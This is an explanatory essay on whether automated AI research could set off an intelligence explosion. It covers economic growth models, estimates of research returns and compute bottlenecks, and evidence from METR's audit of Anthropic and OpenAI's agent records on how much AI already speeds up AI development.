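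As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. This changes once AI does all of it. Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI researchers. If better software halves the computing power that each one needs, the same chips can run two million. The workforce E then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of software now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up. If β is larger, progress slows down.

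Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. They call r the returns to research, because it is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. For software to keep growing at the same rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of E allows λ/β doublings of A. When r is exactly 1, a doubling of software supplies just enough extra researchers to produce the next doubling in the same time.

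Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without r falling below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports the same eighteen-fold rise in the research effort behind chips that Thorstad cites against the Singularity. That is about four doublings of effort, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r is about 5. It would be lower for labour alone, because the measure of research effort includes spending on equipment. Chips still didn't set off an explosion, because better chips didn't automatically lead to more chip researchers, but with AI they might.

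### A worked example

Suppose AI has taken over all AI research, the first doubling of software takes 12 months, and β is 1. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives the results in months for three values of λ.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
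| Fourth | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Total for five doublings | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| Total for ten doublings | 70 | 120 | 242 |

These times depend only on λ − β, so λ = 1 with β = 0.8 would give the same figures as the λ = 1.2 column.

For the first two years, the three cases are hard to tell apart. The first two doublings take 22, 24 or 26 months, and a single delayed product launch could hide the difference. By the tenth doubling, the fastest case has taken about six years and the slowest twenty.

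When progress fades in this model, it slows without stopping. Even with λ = 0.8, software becomes 32 times better in under seven years. Showing that r is below 1 therefore refutes the intelligence explosion but not rapid progress.

With λ = 1.2, the doublings get short enough that infinitely many fit into 93 months. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, researchers typically expect the equation to stop describing reality before then, but possibly only after software has improved by many orders of magnitude.

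The example's most important assumption is full automation. If even one essential step still needs a person, E no longer rises in proportion to A. The example also assumes that the supply of chips is fixed and that λ and β stay constant while software becomes 32 or even 1,024 times better. Nobody has observed λ or β over anything close to that range with AI doing the research.

Assuming a fixed supply of chips probably makes the loop look weaker than it would be. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Both would add computing power, but factories take years to build, so most of the current debate concerns software.

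Treating A as both the software level and the size of the workforce is also a simplification, accurate only for improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Ord points out that the model therefore describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. If software instead makes each researcher cleverer, we have to decide how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth, and nobody knows. Ord regards the model as a kind of lower bound, since AI could work on its intelligence as well as its efficiency.

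### The estimate behind "years in months"

Alan Chan of the research group GovAI wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that automated research could compress years of progress into months. The research organisation Forethought had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

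Chan and colleagues take their numbers from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing papers in them. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, which is how long better software alone recently took to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

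At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so the 17-month period contains a little over three years of progress. Most of the acceleration comes late, so "years in months" describes the end of the period much better than the beginning.

The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress fades. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

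The estimate of λ is also suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. In Ord's version of the equation, λ can't exceed 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. A likely explanation is that AI companies added chips at the same time as researchers, so some of the progress due to chips was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed supply of chips.

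Even if r is correct, the speed depends on how it divides into λ and β. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after 12 doublings, which take about 23 months.

Other problems could make the estimates of r too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and better software tools around the model. Counting published authors is also a crude way to measure research labour, and could bias the estimates in either direction.

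The 17-month calculation also leaves out what might happen on the first day of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model produces, per day. They assume that one researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. Such a jump in the workforce would speed up research immediately unless something else limited it, most obviously the supply of chips for running experiments.

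### Can researchers replace chips?

An AI researcher with an idea still has to test it. If a company has twenty million researchers but only enough chips for a thousand experiments, most of the researchers may have little to do. Alternatively, they might choose their experiments so carefully that they need far fewer.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and chips matter equally at the start, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort stays below double its starting level, no matter how much labour the company adds.

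*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing power, they must find it easy to replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of research computing power to staff with the ratio of their prices and got a σ of 2.58, which would let the software loop continue without more chips.

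They then tried a version in which the important input is the number of experiments run at nearly the scale of the largest current models. These experiments have become more expensive even as computing power has become cheaper, because the models have grown so fast. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

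If σ is above 1, λ and β still determine whether the loop speeds up or fades. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since it would mean that human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to quote as a finding about AI research. Both come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of the most important figures. They assumed that every company's research computing power was always one third of its training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, in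 which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

A wrong ratio would do little harm if it stayed the same, because the method relies on changes over time, but a changing ratio could distort both results. The second result is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that each company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong.

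The version with full-size experiments seems closer to the sceptics' worry, but the other version has better data. Small experiments might help avoid the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one full-size test. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To avoid the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests as models grow. Chan and colleagues note that such predictions already work from very small scales in some cases, and they call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

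### Tasks that still need people

The equation for full automation also fails if some research tasks can't be automated, because those tasks limit the overall pace. If people still do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast as it originally did. At 5% the limit is 20 times, and at 2.5% it is 40. What happens to the loop therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

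*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better technology increases the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction between these effects is useful because the tasks in the model can't easily replace one another. Running more copies of the same AI does little for a task none of them can perform, so at some point only greater capability helps.

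Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough. But they admit that we lack data on which tasks will stay difficult and how much those tasks will slow research.

A loop can also start strongly and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the process but not another. Suppose a model needs two computations that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls by only about half. During the spurt, progress could look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Some improvements also have a low limit from the start. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

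They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design takes far more. This suggests asking what kinds of improvements AI has produced, as well as how many.

### Delays and physical limits

In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately, which leaves out the time it takes to train each new model. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the loop once.

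He proves that software can't become infinitely good by a definite date unless the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a month, for example, at most 12 rounds fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Li and colleagues reach the same result with a version of Chan and colleagues' equation in which improvements start to help only after a fixed delay.

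This rules out the mathematical singularity but not necessarily the intelligence explosion. Suppose each round takes four months, and software becomes 2 times better in the first round, 4 times in the second and 8 times in the third. After a year it is 64 times better, and the pace is still rising. Ord argues that if the loop is strong, we should by default expect growth of this kind, which is faster than exponential but has no date at which it becomes infinite.

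Companies can shorten some delays by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to reach a given level with less training. Neither method can plausibly cut the length of a round to zero, and Ord expects the acceleration to end when companies can't shorten the rounds any further.

Physical limits also guarantee that r will eventually fall below 1, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows how far current software is from that minimum. If it uses ten times the minimum, progress may slow before most people notice that it sped up, but if it uses a million times the minimum, the equation could hold long enough to change the world.

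### How strong is the loop today?

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that, while people still do much of the work, the self-improvement loop probably isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating progress, though it seems to be getting stronger.

They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

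- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
- the increase in capability from better algorithms

They use 1 for the return to research because both the efficiency of algorithms and the total research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5, based on how scores rise with computing power. The product exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

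To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. It wasn't clear then that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a bit more than half the strength it needs.

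This result could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their productivity. They also note that productivity usually rises more on particular tasks than in research as a whole. Both would mean the loop is weaker than it appears.

They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold per year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster too, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

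An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest point. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 12 points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be about 28%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this happened, but they do think each additional point has been helping more than earlier ones did.

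Ramez Naam sees a much larger gap, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noah Smith, who published Naam's argument on his blog, Noahpinion, summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, diminishing returns make each gain in capability less useful, and further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no acceleration yet, whereas METR's report on Anthropic attributes a recent speed-up mostly to AI.

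If Naam means the same product as Cunningham and colleagues, he puts it at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with their 0.56. Much of that difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. If the 16 points had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive instead of four times, and their other numbers stayed the same, they would get Naam's range. Those smaller gains are plausible. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though people's estimates of their own productivity aren't very reliable.

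### Rising costs

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are doubtful because, as Noahpinion describes their argument, each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, even though progress has accelerated. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

If each doubling of software takes more research effort than the one before, that is evidence about β, but it doesn't show that the loop would fade. The effort rises whenever β is positive, even in an intelligence explosion. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much the effort rises. To double software again in the same time, a company needs 2^(1/r) times as many researchers. With r = 1.39, that is 65% more. The previous doubling of software has already doubled the AI workforce, so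 the company has more researchers than it needs and progress speeds up. With r = 0.8, it needs 138% more researchers but has only 100% more, so progress slows down.

Garicano and Imas's observation would therefore count strongly against an explosion if the research effort needed for each doubling more than doubled. A smaller increase would be compatible with Chan and colleagues' forecast. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because companies competing for the same few experts can drive up salaries, which raises the cost of progress even if ideas are no harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index can correct for this, because the price of computing power falls quickly while wages don't.

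### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as quickly as it has at mathematics. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he recalls that in 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that it has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI quickly overtakes people wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, and that AI research allows this too. He also thinks mathematics and AI research both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas.

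Patel also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a human one. That figure is roughly right, since it would work ten times as fast and never stop, and a full week has about four times as many hours as a working week. Extra speed may also be worth more than extra staff, because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate their own work as a large team might.

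The comparison is weakest on how results are checked. Unlike checking a formal proof, testing a new training method for the largest models may require a large, slow experiment, and a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still waits just as long for the result. Patel's argument works well for improvements that researchers can test with small, fast experiments. For the rest, it depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

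Mathematics also shows that producing results and confirming them are separate jobs. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and that three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. That is a small share, but many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, and most AI research has no comparable check.

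### The data that would settle it

These people often seem to be arguing about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but they mostly disagree about particular quantities.

| Who disagrees | About what | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues; Garicano and Imas | β, or how fast ideas get harder to find | Companies' own records of algorithmic progress and research effort since 2024 |
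| Cunningham and colleagues; Naam | How much a more capable model adds to research effort | Trials that give similar teams older or newer models at random |
| Patel; sceptics who expect a shortage of chips | σ, or whether research labour can replace experiments | Trials that vary the staff and computing power of research teams |
| Patel; Naam | The share of research that AI can take over | Records of where people still have to step in |

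Most of this information exists only inside AI companies, if it exists at all. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, a figure their own calculation depends on. They suggest that companies publish their research spending, split between staff, experiments and running AI systems. These figures would help researchers estimate r without revealing how any model works.

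Trials that randomly assign computing power would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling the staff alone would achieve almost nothing, that would support the sceptics. The managers' answers would be guesses, but better informed than anything Whitfill and Wu could get from job advertisements and chip rental prices.

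Waiting to see whether progress speeds up would be risky. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. This observer sees every improvement as it happens and already knows the initial pace. If each improvement makes software 10% better and Chan and colleagues' central estimates are correct, the formula implies that the observer would need to see roughly 29 improvements to keep the risk of error at 5%. By then, software would be about 15 times better, and about two thirds of the time until the equation breaks down would have passed. Real observers would need longer because they see only product launches and what companies choose to publish.

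## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Investigators have more evidence to draw on than product launches. AI companies survey their staff and count the code they write, researchers have run experiments with programmers, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders study its internal data for eleven weeks. Estimates from these sources of how much AI helps range from a slight slowdown to a factor of twelve.

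### The developers who felt faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks. METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The trial is no longer good evidence about how much AI helps programmers, because the tools have changed so much since then. It is still a good reason to distrust impressions, because skilled people who had just done the work got even the direction of the effect wrong.

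METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. And it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once (programs that work through a task step by step on their own).

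Becker and colleagues therefore call the new data an unreliable signal. METR (2026) nonetheless concluded in its February 2026 progress report that newer models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025. The refusals fit that conclusion, but the developers in the first trial were also sure that AI was helping them, when it wasn't.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the available evidence, with the weakest first.

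| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff impressions | How much faster people feel | People misjudge their own speed |
| Lines of code | How much code a company produces | More code may be longer, worse or less useful code |
| Benchmark trends | How fast models improve on tests | The trend doesn't reveal its cause, and tests favour tasks with checkable answers |
| Controlled trials | How AI changes the time a task takes | Keen users drop out, and faster tasks may not mean faster research |
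| Outside audits with internal access | The pace of a whole company, and its likely causes | The company controls what auditors see and what they can publish |

The order of the last two depends on the question, because a trial is better at showing that AI caused a change, while an audit is better at showing whether the whole company got faster.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's workplace chat, staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's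 productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a previous staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Surveys can still be useful. METR (2026), which runs one itself, calls them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, mainly because they are cheap and can address questions that other methods can't. Better questions also make surveys more informative. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth a full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still guesses,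 but respondents probably think harder when weighing agents against colleagues than when picking a multiplier.

Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared software as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

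Kwa (2026), who works at METR, nevertheless concluded from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. A simple formula, not his own, shows how such an argument can work. Let C be the amount of code, R everything else that researchers do, and a the weight of code in research:

output = C^a × R^(1−a)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output doubles if a is one third, rises 2.8-fold if a is one half, and rises 1.5-fold if a is one fifth. Kwa assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the real increase in code is less than threefold. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he admits that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

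The quality of AI-written code was a problem in 2025. METR (2025) gave an AI agent some tasks from its trial and found that the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. That result is also old, but anyone who counts code should still check how much of it survives review and how much needs fixing later.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

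Anthropic's main published measurement uses AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, the company makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval reflects the uncertainty under one way of analysing the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier numbers are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

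METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from training compute growing faster than before. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace rose from 15 index points a year to 28.5, AI would account for 10.8 of the extra 13.5 points. Without AI the pace would be 17.7, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast, not twice as fast. If the pace really rose by a factor of only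 1.3, the same share implies that AI adds only about a fifth to the pace.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. The assessment is therefore decent evidence that AI measurably speeds up AI research, but not yet evidence that AI can do the research without people. A twofold speedup is also well short of the sixfold speedup needed to fit three years of progress into six months.

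METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the public can't weigh the reasoning.

METR says its estimate may be too high if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if AECI relies too much on tasks with checkable answers. It says the estimate may be too low if recent increases in some growth rates continue, or if AI takes over more research tasks. AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

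The point about checkable tasks seems the most important of these. If Patel is right that AI improves fastest on tasks where it can check its answers, scores on an index of such tasks could start rising twice as fast while AI's judgement about which experiment to run improved no faster than before.

METR doesn't seem to have hoped for or expected its result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That makes wishful analysis less likely, but METR's data could still contain an error.

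### Acceleration or catching up?

The strongest published challenge concerns the cause of Anthropic's acceleration and comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that began in 2024 and now covers METR's report. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change shouldn't be the same improvement in training, arriving a year later.

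Epoch AI found evidence of the earlier change in its own data. On three of four measures, two separate trends fit the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), so even that acceleration has no single agreed cause.

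METR and nostalgebraist agree that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but they disagree about 2026. METR thinks AI assistance had become the main cause by October. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic would have kept up the same pace with much weaker assistants.

OpenAI offers a rough test, because it changed its method in 2024 and its researchers now use coding agents heavily. If agents can double the pace of research, OpenAI's progress should be speeding up a second time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Epoch AI's figure for the industry's best models is 14 points a year since late 2024. That would be a 17% increase, though it may only reflect differences between the two versions of the index. This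 small difference is the best reason to doubt that agents alone have such a large effect. But OpenAI's average includes months in 2025 when agents were much weaker, so it could hide a recent rise.

Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much of it came from AI. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments, data and AI agents. Spending on running agents is hard to classify because it is both an input and a form of AI assistance.

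Anthropic could double its pace without changing the public trend, because Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any company and doesn't register a company that is catching up. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, and a rival that is 10 points behind starts gaining 28.5. The rival draws level after about eight months, and until then the public trend doesn't change. After that it has to steepen, provided the rival keeps up its pace and releases its best models. Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic has now caught up. If so, the public index should soon climb faster, and if it is still rising by 14 points a year in late 2027, either METR's estimate will look too high or the acceleration will have faded.

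Anthropic's own system cards, the technical reports that come with its models, gave lower figures than METR's. According to thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Unreleased models account for some of the gap. METR's analysis includes three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Infobae reports that this is why METR's figure is higher. The three estimates don't independently confirm one another, since they all describe one company's models and rely on largely the same data.

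### How many releases does it take?

Model scores vary around the trend. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that the Mythos result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up. He also considered an unusually large increase in training compute as an explanation, because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model.

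Simple statistics can show how much data it takes to tell a faster trend from noise. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year before a change and 28.5 after it. We fit a line to n releases after the change, spaced Δ years apart, whose scores typically miss the line by σ points. The standard error of the slope, meaning the typical size of the mistake in it, is

σ / (Δ × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

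A test with a 5% false alarm rate will detect a real change 80% of the time if the change is about 2.8 standard errors. With a release every two months and a σ of 2 points, the standard error after four releases is 5.4 points a year, so a change of 13.5 points a year is only 2.5 standard errors. After five releases the standard error falls to 3.8, and the same change is 3.6 standard errors, which is enough. The table gives the number of releases needed in other cases and the number of months from the first release to the last.

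| | 1.9 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 points | 5 releases, 8 months | 8 releases, 14 months | 9 releases, 16 months |
| σ = 4 points | 7 releases, 12 months | 12 releases, 22 months | 14 releases, 26 months |

A year of data from one company can be enough to detect a doubling in speed. If the true speed-up is 1.3 or 1.4 times, a year is too short, and an analyst could easily report that nothing has changed, so a steady trend doesn't rule out a speed-up of that size. An apparent acceleration may also be a false alarm, because checking several companies and many possible starting dates gives plenty of chances to find one by luck.

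The table is optimistic because it assumes that we know the old pace exactly, know how noisy the scores are, and chose the date of the change before looking at the scores. It also assumes that the releases are independent. dprkay, a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart, notes in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that two of the unreleased entries share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. Each pair may be two versions of the same underlying model, in which case counting both makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

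A one-time jump can also look like faster growth. The calculation above lets the new line start at any height, so it doesn't count a single jump at the start as faster growth. Dprkay finds that METR's data fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. On this reading, METR's assessment rules out a jump alone, but the lasting acceleration would be smaller than 1.9. The difference between a jump and lasting acceleration matters a lot for the feedback loop, because a bigger model that Anthropic could build only once would raise the scores without speeding up later progress.

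*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates for the index. These estimates should help outsiders replace the assumed 2 or 4 points with real figures, but they won't show why the scores are rising.

A faster pace is also much easier to detect than one that keeps rising, as it would in an intelligence explosion. If one company gains a steady 28.5 points over a year and another speeds up evenly from 20 points a year to 37, both gain the same total. Halfway through the year they are only about two points apart, no more than the noise in a single release. This is why Li and colleagues' ideal observer needed roughly 29 improvements. We can't yet tell from METR's data whether Anthropic moved to a new, steady pace or is still speeding up.

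### What agents manage in real research

OpenAI has published records of what its agents do at work. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. An update on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives more detail.

Agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

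- 79% when agents monitor training runs
- 72% when they answer technical questions
- 29% when they build environments for training and testing models
- 25% when they write the software that runs finished models

OpenAI warns that the figures depend on the quality of the models and on which tasks researchers hand over, which may change as the models improve. The success rate understates the improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

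The amount of work agents do has grown even faster than their success rate. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent working day, and the number of these days per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at public prices, up from $1,500 in September. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

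These figures describe effort, and OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the important ideas. Those working on safety and later stages of training attributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to humans, though models helped carry them out. Some who work on initial training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them thought he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

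Naam argues that records like these show how misleading benchmarks are. The best-known benchmark measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the time horizon on METR's chart rises from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam calculates that on real tasks, at the same success rate, agents have a time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on the index and METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

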